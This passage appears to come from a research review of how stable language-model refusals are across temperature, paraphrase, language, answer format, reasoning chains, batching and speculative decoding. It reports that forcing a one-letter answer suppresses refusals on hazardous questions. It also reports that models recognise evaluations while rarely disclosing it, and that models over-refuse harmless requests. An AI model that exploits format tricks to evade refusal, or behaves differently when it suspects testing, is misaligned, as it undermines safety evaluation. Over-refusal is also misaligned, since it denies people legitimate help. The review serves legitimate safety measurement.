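| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

Larsen advises testers to take one response under greedy decoding, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures, and ten when mixing temperatures. These sample sizes are meant to give more than 97% agreement with the majority.

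This advice is broadly sound, but the agreement figures are too high because the sampled responses also help determine the majority they are compared with. If a model refused and complied equally often, one response would match the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time, but the majority of a new group only half the time. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, only the full set of five exceeded 97% agreement, and it matches its own majority by definition. The study therefore doesn't show how many responses are enough at those temperatures.

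### What the 18% to 28% includes

Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts had at least one label flip, but more than half of those prompts never got full compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the figure dropped to 11.4%, so the other 13.5% of prompts had moved only between refusal and partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as full compliance instead gave 17.8%. The 11.4% figure is most relevant to a tester who wants to know how often a model gives full help in some samples but not in others.

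Many of the least stable prompts asked for copyrighted text. Larsen used keywords to find 112 such prompts, and 89.3% of them were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking prompts and none of the 15 about self-harm. The copyright prompts had an average index of 0.568, and 45.9% of the responses to them complied in full. Most people would consider a reproduced song lyric much less dangerous than working attack code, but both count equally in the flip rate. Copyright prompts matter to a publisher's lawyers, but a flip rate that excludes them is more useful to someone worried about weapons or cyberattacks.

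The judge caused some of the flips. At temperature 0, rounding differences on the server can change the text, but Llama 3.1 8B still gave five identical responses for 643 prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B for 154. The judge gave mixed labels to identical responses for one of these Llama prompts and nine of the Qwen prompts, which accounts for nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen's prompts, it would have produced about 51 flips by itself. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made its labels less consistent.

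Larsen also used a second judge. For the two models whose responses both judges labelled, the flip rate was 26.8%, and it fell to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed. Larsen warns against attributing the difference to judge error, because the responses judges disagree on are often borderline, and a model that produces borderline responses may really be inconsistent about refusing.

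*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) also reports some instability under greedy decoding. Only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly from one run to the next, and the refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. The changes nearly cancelled out in the totals.

### Why higher temperature did not mean more compliance

Flips became more common as Larsen raised the temperature, but full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0 (3.0% of responses). Larsen suggests that random sampling may produce less coherent text, which a judge would not count as real help.

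Sampling can also lower compliance without making the text worse. A model that is only slightly more likely to answer a prompt than to refuse it will answer every time under greedy decoding but often refuse at temperature 1.

Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 harmful prompts under greedy decoding and refuses the rest. At temperature 1, it answers each of those 10 with probability 60% and each of the other 90 with probability 2%. The expected number of answers falls from 10 to 6 + 1.8 = 7.8, so the model is safer on average, even though it now sometimes answers the 90 prompts it always refused before. With five samples per prompt at temperature 1, about 18 prompts would get both an answer and a refusal, compared with none under perfectly repeatable greedy decoding.

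Larsen did not test either explanation. The data fit the second in one respect, because within each model the less stable prompts also had higher compliance, so many of their responses could change from compliance to something else.

### A frontier model with few mixed prompts

Larsen's models are small, and newer, larger ones may behave differently. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) sampled four frontier models five times per prompt at temperature 1. The prompts asked for misleading rhetoric, such as a personal attack on an opponent in a debate. Kanke combined 80 claims with 15 ways of making the request, for 1,200 prompts per model.

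GPT-5.5 refused 52.8% of the time on average, but it usually did the same thing each time it was given the same prompt. It refused all five times for 48.4% of prompts and never for 44.1%, which leaves 7.5% with mixed results. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 almost never refused, so their results could vary little between samples.

For GPT-5.5, one sample per prompt would have given a good estimate of the average and the right majority label for nearly all prompts. But five samples would almost certainly miss an answer that appears once in a thousand tries. Misleading rhetoric is also a mild harm, so the result may not carry over to requests for dangerous technical help.

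### One hundred samples per prompt

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts stress testing from electronics, where engineers run parts under stress to find faults sooner. The method, APST, sends the same prompt many times, treats each response as an independent trial and estimates the probability that a response fails. Multiplying that probability by the expected number of queries gives the expected number of failures in use.

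Broadwater, an independent researcher, tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. Broadwater sampled each prompt three times at temperature 0 in a conventional test, then used APST to sample it 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Gemma and GPT-OSS had nearly equal safety scores in the conventional test, at 0.978 and 0.989. Under APST at temperature 0, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time.

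The number of samples can't explain this gap, although Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples hides differences in reliability. With the same prompts, temperature and scoring, the expected average is the same for three samples per prompt as for 100. The study gives 1 point for a safe response, half a point for a response that neither refuses nor gives clear harmful help, and nothing for other failures. On that scale, the labels from Gemma's 100-sample run give an average score of about 0.88. Random error in the average of 270 responses would have a standard deviation of at most 0.03, so something else must have differed between the two tests, possibly the labelling.

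The comparison also depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures were responses that did not explicitly refuse. The judge's instructions required this label even if the model steered a harmful request towards a safe topic, which other studies would count as a good outcome. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text, which is seldom dangerous.

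Temperature made little difference to the failure rates of three of the models. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

Repeated sampling is affordable for small models. Broadwater puts the cost of testing one model on 225 prompts at about $0.06 with three samples per prompt and $0.95 with 50. The estimated average changed little after 20 to 50 samples per prompt, but estimating the rate of a rare failure on a single prompt takes many more.

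### Keeping refusals at high temperature

Some users want high temperatures because they make creative writing more varied. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (RGD) is a method for keeping a model's greedy refusals at such settings. It works in four steps:

1. The server starts a greedy response and compares each of its first three tokens with a list of known refusal openings.
2. If the text stops matching every opening on the list, the server discards it and samples a normal response at the chosen temperature.
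3. If the text still matches after three tokens, the server continues greedily, and it switches to sampling if a later token breaks the match.
4. If the greedy response finishes as a match, the user receives it as the refusal.

For example, "I'm" could begin "I'm sorry", so the server continues. If the next token is "happy", no refusal on the list matches, and sampling begins from the original prompt. The server keeps its computation for the prompt, so it doesn't have to process the prompt twice.

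The researchers tested seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts, using ten seeds at each of three temperatures. At temperature 2.0, ordinary sampling kept an average of 91.9% of the refusals from greedy decoding, and RGD kept 98.3%. The difference was larger for a user who tries the same prompt ten times. Ordinary sampling produced at least one coherent non-refusal for 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, compared with 1.5% to 11.9% for RGD.

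RGD added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time for prompts that the model did not refuse. Writing a complete greedy response first would have nearly doubled the response time. A variant that also uses the model's internal activity to predict a refusal added at most 0.5%.

The list of openings misses some refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B, the server sent 20.3% of greedy refusals to ordinary sampling, though about four-fifths of the resulting responses were still refusals. The method also preserves the model's greedy behavior, including refusals of harmless requests, and adds no protection against harmful requests that the model already answers.

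### The average, the worst case or the majority

Researchers disagree about which figure a safety test should report, and the choice can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A answers each of 100 harmful prompts 2% of the time, while model B always answers three of them and never answers the other 97. Model A has the lower average answer rate, 2% against 3%, but if each prompt is sampled 50 times, A will answer about 64 of the prompts at least once and B will still answer only three.

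| Reported figure | Model A | Model B | Deployment question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of responses that answer | 2% | 3% | How many harmful answers will normal use produce? |
| Prompts answered at least once in 100 tries | 87% | 3% | What can a persistent user obtain? |
| Prompts answered in most tries | 0% | 3% | Which requests will usually succeed? |

The average is useful to a company that wants to predict the number of incidents, which is how Broadwater uses it. If the average is 2%, a service that receives 100,000 such requests would expect 2,000 harmful answers. The accuracy of that prediction depends on how closely the test prompts match real traffic, and the average does not measure whether a model refuses the right requests. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, sampled 19 models five times on each of 141 biology prompts with different levels of risk.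 Grok 4.20 was the best at refusing risky prompts while answering harmless ones, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

Angell and colleagues argue for measuring the worst case, because a model that receives billions of queries will eventually produce even its rarest responses. Their worst-case figure is relevant when a single harmful answer, such as a usable recipe for a weapon, is enough to do damage and users can retry freely. Any report of it has to state the number of tries and the temperature, since almost any model looks unsafe after enough attempts.

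The worst case is expensive to measure directly. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples to find with 95% confidence. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful responses more often, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the change:

estimated risk = average of h × (p / q)

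Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, p is the response's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful response, that response counts as one hundredth of a harmful response. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

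Larsen uses the majority label as the reference for a correct result. The majority is easy to reproduce, so it is useful for checking whether an update has changed a model's usual decision on a prompt. It also describes a system that generates several responses and follows the majority, which Larsen recommends for high-stakes uses. But an ordinary user receives one response, and a request that the model answers in 8 of 20 tries can still count as refused. Among the prompts that received at least one fully compliant response in Larsen's data, the median expected number of tries to get one was two. That figure covers only the prompts most likely to get such a response, because it excludes those that got none in 20 tries. If a tester publishes the number of refusals and answers for each prompt, readers can calculate the average, the majority, and the worst case for up to as many tries as the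 test included.

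## How stable are refusals when the prompt is reworded or reformatted?

Rewording a harmless request can change its refusal rate from 0% to over 80%. However, some models refuse nearly every harmful request, whether it is in English, Spanish or Chinese. Refusal rates seem to change most when the request is close to a model's boundary between safe and unsafe, or when the prompt restricts the form of the answer. Most of the evidence comes from small open models.

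### Harmless requests in other words

*Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked for recommendations of doctors, nursing homes, restaurants and other services in several different wordings. In one of its three test conditions, 31% of requests about doctors and 40% of those about nursing homes led to outright refusals. The wording that asked for a list never led to a refusal, while two that asked for advice or about trust did so 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. Asking whom to trust is arguably a different request from asking for names, but someone looking for a doctor could easily use either wording.

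Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested paraphrases on a larger scale. They took 2,000 harmless but risky-sounding prompts from public collections and generated five paraphrases of each. They then gave the 10,724 prompts that remained after automatic checks to nine models at temperature 0. Two Llama 2 models refused 59% and 62% of the prompts. The other seven refused between 1.9% (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 8.2% (OpenAI's o3).

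These rates don't show how often a model refuses one paraphrase of a request and answers another. GPT-4o mini, for example, refused 409 prompts. If each refusal was for a different request, the model was inconsistent on about a fifth of the 2,000 requests. But it was perfectly consistent if it refused every version of some requests and no version of the rest.

The study also reports a "confusion rate". It compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model answered, which may be versions of other requests, and counts the refusal if a combined measure of differences in token representations and probabilities exceeds a threshold. The rate is therefore not the share of requests for which the model refused some versions and answered others. Some paraphrases may also have changed the request, because the checks accepted similarity scores as low as 0.60 out of 1.

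Anonto and colleagues identified refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", which can hide changes in behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), for example, made 140 comparisons while varying how prompts framed a task. It found significant effects in 1 comparison using a keyword rule and in 21 using a language-model judge.

### The effect of a single alarming word

Changing one word in a harmless prompt can make a model much less likely to refuse it. *Which Words a Model Fears* tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters and sampled ten responses per prompt. The researchers took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a neutral word instead changed them by at most 2 points, so the drop did not come from editing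 alone.

The researchers used a model's internal activity to find an influential word in each prompt, so their figures show how much a well-chosen word can matter. An ordinary rewording would probably have less effect.

Adding an alarming word can also make a model refuse a harmless request. The researchers picked 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused less than 1% of the time and appended words such as slurs and terms for violent crimes. This raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than appending neutral words did. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of the request, so it was in effect answering a different question.

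The words most strongly linked to refusals differed among the eight models, although 60 words ranked in the top 1% for all of them. Word choice also affected refusals of harmful requests, so two safety tests can give different refusal rates partly because their prompts use different words.

Training may contribute to this sensitivity. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that paired a refusal statement with the reason for it. Models that saw 15 different refusal statements answered more harmless but risky-sounding requests than models that always saw the same one. Models trained on the reasons alone answered even more. Training on a stock refusal sentence may therefore make it easier for a model to link refusal to superficial features of a prompt.

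*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* looked for another explanation in the internal state of Llama 2 7B. Harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes formed visibly separate groups in a middle layer but overlapped more in later ones. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a two-dimensional picture of a much more complex internal state.

### Language, context and typing errors

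Models can also refuse harmless prompts more often in some languages than in others. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, an older 7-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Qwen and Llama models refused roughly 22% to 33% in most languages, and Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused the fewest.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared nine ways of combining languages within a harmful prompt. Across four models, refusal rates changed by 0.5 to 13.7 percentage points in comparisons involving Spanish and by −0.5 to 5.3 points in those involving Chinese. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the time in every combination, which is reassuring for a recent commercial model, although rates that high leave little room for an increase. Mistral had the lowest refusal rate in English and the largest Spanish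 effect, but four models are too few to show that the two are related.

Statements about the user can unintentionally increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small open models refused more requests about criminal cases when the prompt first mentioned a lawyer or a supreme court. The researchers then paraphrased these statements and retested them on 200 prompts from the most frequently refused category. Llama's refusal counts changed by only one. Apertus, another open model, went from 34 refusals to 57 with the lawyer statement and from 29 to 55 with the court statement. Mentioning a legal role still raised refusals after paraphrasing, but the new wording raised Apertus's refusal rate by a further 12 to 13 percentage points.

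Refusals also depend on how firmly the prompt demands an answer. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to judge whether texts were offensive. When the prompt did not force an answer, five open models refused between 40% and 74% of the time, and models generally refused less when the prompt was stricter. It found little variation on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, so the effect is likely to be larger on sensitive subjects.

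There is less evidence about how typos affect refusals. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) put typos in up to 16 tokens of a prompt and found that larger models kept more of their accuracy, but it did not measure refusals.

Telling a model that it is being tested can make it refuse more often. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Garg, Mitra and colleagues gave four open models the same requests with and without a statement that the conversation was a scored safety test. Across English and five Indian languages, the statement raised refusals by 13.8 points for harmful requests and 3.9 points for harmless ones. The models had 24 to 72 billion parameters and ran without reasoning, so the effect on frontier models may differ. Models can also recognise a test from the prompt itself, and may do so without changing what they do.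 In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In earlier AISI tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. These figures don't measure changes in behaviour, and the effect of a model's own suspicion is harder to study than that of an explicit statement. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), Qwen 3 32B refused more often when its reasoning returned to the subject of testing, but the researchers could not establish that these thoughts caused the refusals.

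### When the prompt asks for a letter

Models often refuse open-ended questions on hazardous subjects but can answer the same questions in multiple-choice form. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with Qwen's reasoning switched off. It used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions that measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

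In the multiple-choice version, the prompt listed the options and told the model to reply with only a letter. The researchers took the most probable next token as the answer and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal. For the open version, they removed the options and reworded 830 questions that didn't make sense without them. They sampled ten responses per question from Llama and eight from Qwen at temperature 0.7, then searched the text for refusal phrases.

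Llama refused in 3,713 of its 36,680 open responses (10.1%), and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (1.3%), so most questions in the benchmark did not trigger refusals. Even the questions that Llama refused in at least six of ten open responses almost never led to a refusal in multiple-choice form. The models also answered the multiple-choice versions of these questions correctly about as often as those of questions they never refused, so choosing the correct letter did not predict whether a model would answer the open version.

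#### What happens between the layers

A model processes a prompt through a series of layers, which each update its internal state. The researchers used a tuned lens, a small trained converter for each layer, to estimate the model's next-token prediction at that layer. They tracked the correct letter in the multiple-choice version and a typical first word of a refusal in the open version. For Llama, this word was "I", which began 99.5% of its refusals and only 1.7% of its other responses.

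| Change in token probability | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter rises, multiple choice | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| First word of a refusal rises, open form | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |

In the multiple-choice version, the probability of a refusal stayed near zero throughout. In the open version, it had begun to rise several layers before the point where the letter appeared in the multiple-choice version, so the model did not choose the letter simply because it appeared first. The multiple-choice prompt seems to have kept the refusal from starting.

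A second measurement supports this for Llama. It is the similarity between the model's internal state at layer 11 and a pattern of activity associated with refusal. On questions that Llama usually refused, the similarity was about 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones 0.34, so even the open-form questions scored much closer to harmless prompts than to plainly harmful ones. In Qwen, the difference between the formats was weak and was based on only 67 refused questions.

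To test for a causal link, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. Attention heads are components that carry information between tokens. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. This suggests that the two responses compete, but the refusal word was still unlikely. In Qwen, refusals did not return.

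The instruction to reply with only a letter mattered more than the presence of options. With options but no such instruction, Llama's probability of producing the refusal word was about 0.5 on questions it usually refused in open form. Adding the instruction lowered that probability to about 0.05. Results were similar for three versions of the instruction, and whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user's message.

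#### What a multiple-choice score can be compared with

A single letter chosen in a multiple-choice test helps a user much less than a written explanation, so answering a WMDP question is not necessarily a safety failure. Because models almost never refuse these questions, the score measures what a model knows and is a poor guide to what it would agree to explain. Two models could both score 60% even if one refused half of the open-ended versions of the questions and the other refused none.

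A gap between a multiple-choice capability score and an open-ended refusal score can come from the format as well as from the difference between knowledge and refusal. Testers can separate these two causes by asking the same questions in both formats, provided they report refusals and wrong answers separately in the open-ended one. The size of the format effect varies by test. Epifantsev and colleagues cite 2026 work by David Gringras in which switching between the two formats shifted safety scores on identical items by 5 to 20 points.

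Besides the format, the paper's comparison changed the system prompt and the method of detecting refusals, and it used sampling for the open-ended version. Recording only the most probable token could miss an occasional refusal, but it is unlikely to miss refusals on questions that Llama refused most of the time.

### Refusals that form during reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their final response, so a refusal can be settled partway through the chain. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested how much refusal depends on the chain of thought. They gave four open models 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, sampled five chains of thought per prompt and sampled five final responses from each chain. A judge scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer.

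If the model's decision were settled before its reasoning began, responses from the same reasoning chain would vary as much as responses from different chains. The table compares the average standard deviation of the scores when only the prompt was fixed and when both the prompt and the chain were fixed.

| Model | Average score | Prompt fixed | Prompt and chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
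| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this drop would occur even if the chain had no influence. Suppose a model refuses in 24 of 25 responses and fully complies in one. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.20, but the average within the five groups is only 0.08, because it is 0.40 in the group with the compliant response and 0 in the other four. The halving for the two DeepSeek models is therefore weaker evidence of the chain's influence than it looks, but GPT-OSS-20B's drop of more than 90% is too large to explain this way.

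The effect of the reasoning is clearer in individual prompts. For a request about credit card fraud, the distilled Llama model refused in all ten responses from each of three reasoning chains and fully complied in all ten from each of the other two. The prompt was the same every time, so the reasoning determined whether the model refused.

To find where in the chain the outcome became fixed, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 prompts per model for which different chains led to different outcomes. They kept the first sentence of a chain and had the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. In the distilled Llama model, the outcomes often stopped varying after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, they settled more gradually.

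For the fraud request, the distilled Llama model's average score was 0.00 after one opening sentence and 0.98 after another with nearly the same meaning, over 15 continuations each. The distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same larger DeepSeek model, averaged 0.13 and 1.00 after the same two openings. Both models may have inherited a link between certain openings and refusal.

A distilled model learns by imitating another model's reasoning, so it may copy the form of deliberation without weighing the request. GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, which could explain why its decisions formed more slowly, but so could its larger size. The experiment included no frontier models, and the sentence-by-sentence results cover only prompts chosen because the outcome depended on the reasoning chain. For such prompts, a tester who samples many final responses from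 one chain learns little about how often the model refuses, and needs to sample new chains as well.

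## Do batching and speculative decoding change refusals?

Batching and speculative decoding make servers faster and should not change what a model writes. In small open models, both occasionally turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse, usually on less than 1% of test items. The main exception is speculative decoding with relaxed checks, which can greatly weaken refusals while lowering capability scores much less.

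### A batching effect that shrank on review

In batching, a server runs several requests through the model together, which changes how numbers are rounded. Batch size may matter little once a batch contains more than one request. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical shift in the logit margin varied by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026), an independent researcher, tested whether batch size affects refusals. The study ran the same prompts under greedy decoding at batch sizes from 1 to 32 and counted how often a response's label changed. The safety items were harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that test for bias. Capability questions from MMLU and similar tests served as controls. If batching disturbs outputs at random, labels should change about equally often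 in both groups. More frequent changes among the safety items would suggest that refusals are especially fragile.

The first study covered three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. A program labeled the responses, and its labels changed more often on safety items (0.51%) than on capability items (0.14%). However, the program sometimes counted a reworded refusal as a change of decision. Kadadekar read 63 candidate changes and judged only 17 to be real, though nobody else checked these judgments. Counting only those 17 lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%, or one item in 600.

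The review also weakens the comparison with capability. A program that looks for an option letter is less likely to misscore a reworded answer, so scoring errors probably inflated the safety figure more than the capability figure. Kadadekar does not give a corrected rate for each group, so it is unclear whether the safety rate would still be higher after correction.

A larger study of 15 models found that, overall, labels changed no more often on safety items than on capability items. The rate on safety items was 0.94 times the rate on capability items. Across models, the safety rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%, and the type of safety training made no detectable difference. These labels also came from matching text patterns, without manual review, so the rates may be too high.

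The best predictor of changed safety labels was how often a model's text changed at all (a correlation of 0.91). Part of this correlation is automatic, because a fixed scoring rule can give a different label only if the text changes. It is still useful because a tester can compare texts from two batch sizes without labelling them, then look more closely at models whose text changes often.

Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch, and found no overall effect across 14,250 records. However, the test could reliably detect only changes of 4.7 percentage points or more, about 30 times larger than an effect of 0.16 points. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch.

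The three studies disagree about the direction of the changes:

| Study | Changes to a less safe label | Changes to a safer label |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, after a correction to the scoring program | 26 | 18 |
| Fifteen models | 81 | 159 |
| Different neighbours in the batch | 28 | 3 |

The 26 to 18 split could easily be due to chance, and many of those 44 changes were probably scoring errors, since manual review confirmed only 17. The 15-model study has the most data and leans towards more refusals. The last row leans strongly towards less safe behaviour, but it contains only 31 changes. Together, the counts give no reason to expect batching to make models in general less safe or more cautious.

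The evidence on the cause is clearer. Kadadekar reran 55 items whose labels had previously changed, using vLLM on one H100 GPU. In standard mode, 22 labels and 25 texts changed. With batch-invariant kernels, which fix the order of additions, none did. Since only the kernels differed, rounding must have caused the 22 label changes. Kadadekar chose these items because they had changed before, so 22 out of 55 is not a general flip rate.

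### How speculative decoding works

A large model normally makes one full pass through its layers for every token, and it spends much of that pass reading its weights from memory. Checking extra tokens in the same pass therefore adds little time. In *SpecPilot*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2026) found that the matrix multiplications in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model took 17.88 milliseconds for one token and 18.58 for 64.

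Speculative decoding takes advantage of this. Under greedy decoding, it works as follows:

1. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, for example five.
2. The large model processes all five in one pass and computes its own top token at each position.
3. The software compares the two from left to right and keeps the draft's tokens for as long as they match.
4. At the first mismatch, it inserts the large model's token and discards the rest of the draft. If all five match, it adds one more token from the large model.

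Suppose the draft model proposes "Sure, here is how" but the large model's top first token is "Sorry". The software discards the entire draft and writes "Sorry". Every token in the response is the large model's top token given the text before it, so the response should be exactly what the large model would have produced alone. A poor draft model therefore makes the server slower but shouldn't make it less safe.

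Rounding can still change the output under speculative decoding, because the large model processes several positions at once instead of one. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports that processing the last five tokens together moved logits by up to about 0.1 on one system, even without a draft model, which is enough to swap two nearly tied tokens. When Li and colleagues compared a standard speculative system with ordinary decoding, the two tokens at the first difference in each response were at most 0.232 nats apart. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* documentation describes the method as lossless only up to hardware precision.

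Above temperature 0, the software can't simply compare top tokens. It accepts a draft token x with probability

min(1, q(x) / p(x))

where q is the large model's probability for the token and p is the draft model's. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model underrated, in proportion to q − p. For example, say the draft model gives "Sure" 80% and "Sorry" 20%, while the large model gives them 10% and 90%. The draft model proposes "Sure" 80% of the time, and the software accepts it one time in eight, so "Sure" appears in 10% of responses. "Sorry" appears in the other 90%. These are the large model's own probabilities.

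### Refusals with and without a draft model

In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), Kadadekar tested whether the draft model can influence refusals in practice. The study paired target models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with draft models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion, and its core contains 16,783 samples. The main comparison ran 953 prompts on three model pairs, giving 2,859 responses with speculative decoding to compare with responses from ordinary decoding.

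Of the 2,859 outputs compared, 2,592 (90.66%) were identical. Among the 267 that differed, 10 had a different safety label and 1 had a different capability label. Refusal rates on AdvBench were the same with and without the draft model, at 79%, 97% and 98% for the three model pairs.

Safety labels changed on 10 items, about 0.7% of the safety items, and capability labels changed on 1, about 0.07% of the rest. This resembles the first batching result and calls for the same caution. These labels also came from text-pattern matching, and Kadadekar reports no manual review of the 10 safety changes. Answers to multiple-choice questions are also likely to be short, so fewer tokens could change.

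Kadadekar then trained a draft model to prefer harmful responses. Alone, it refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original draft model. When paired with the unchanged large model, the two draft models led to exactly the same text on all 4,006 samples. This result is expected in theory and is a demanding check of the software. The paper doesn't report an acceptance rate for the harmful draft model, though a clear drop would have confirmed that the server was using it.

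The study's total of more than 60,000 samples overstates its evidence. Of the 44,066 additional samples with a matching comparison, 32,048 came from the altered drafts or from repeating the runs with new random seeds, which have no effect at temperature 0. Their text was identical to text already in the core, so they add no evidence about how often other prompts would flip.

#### Why the text changes more than the refusal rate

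Switching the number format from FP16 to BF16 changed far more text, but no safety rate moved by more than 2.7 percentage points. Kadadekar describes 36% to 53% as the share of outputs that stayed identical in one place and as the share of output that changed in another, so roughly half changed under either reading.

*Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) independently found the same contrast between text and scores. It tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that drafts and checks its own tokens. The model's text matched ordinary greedy decoding on 45% of 1,190 prompts in BF16, 87% in FP16 and 100% in FP32. Scores in mathematics, programming and instruction following showed no consistent loss. In BF16, 88% of English grammar corrections matched but only 11% of English poems did, probably because a poem has many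 more places where two words are almost equally good. The study did not measure refusals.

A refusal rate can hold steady even when the text of responses changes, for the same reasons a benchmark score can. Most changes don't affect the result, such as "cause damage" for "create damage" in the test by Koziev and colleagues, and flips between refusing and complying partly cancel out. Refusals also change less often than text because usually only a few tokens near the start decide whether a response is a refusal, while any of several hundred can change its wording.

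### What a 3-point margin can show

An ordinary significance test asks whether two rates differ. If it finds no difference, the rates may be equal or the test may be too small to tell. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester chooses a margin, which Kadadekar set at 3 percentage points, and the test passes only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. In the usual version, this means that both ends of

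d ± 1.645 × SE

must lie between −3 and +3, where d is the measured difference and SE is its standard error.

For example, suppose a model refuses 79 of 100 prompts with speculative decoding and 79 of another 100 without it. The difference is zero, but its standard error is 5.8 points, so the interval runs from −9.5 to +9.5 and the test fails. Passing would take about 1,000 prompts in each group. Using the same prompts in both groups helps, because then only prompts whose outcome changes add uncertainty. If one of 100 prompts changes from refused to answered and another changes from answered to refused, the interval is about ±2.3 points and the test passes.

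Kadadekar reports that 25 of 27 comparisons in the core passed. In the other two, both versions got every capability question right, which makes the standard error zero, so the formula doesn't work.

Some of the reported passes are hard to accept, though. In BF16, one Qwen model's rate on the jailbreak test rose from 40.8% to 43.5%, and Kadadekar counts this 2.7-point rise as a pass. The usual test would have needed about 7,900 paired prompts to rule out a difference above 3 points, even if every flip had gone the same way, but the study had 4,006 samples per pair of models across all its tests. "Pass" therefore seems to mean only that the measured difference was below 3 points. Kadadekar also estimates that the study could reliably detect only effects of at least 7.4 to 8.3 points in one pair of models.

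A simpler calculation supports the main conclusion for FP16. Labels changed on 10 of 1,404 safety items, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of changes at about 1.3%. Even if every change had been toward unsafe, the overall safety rate would probably have moved by less than 1.3 points. This limit applies to the three pairs combined, not to each model or type of request.

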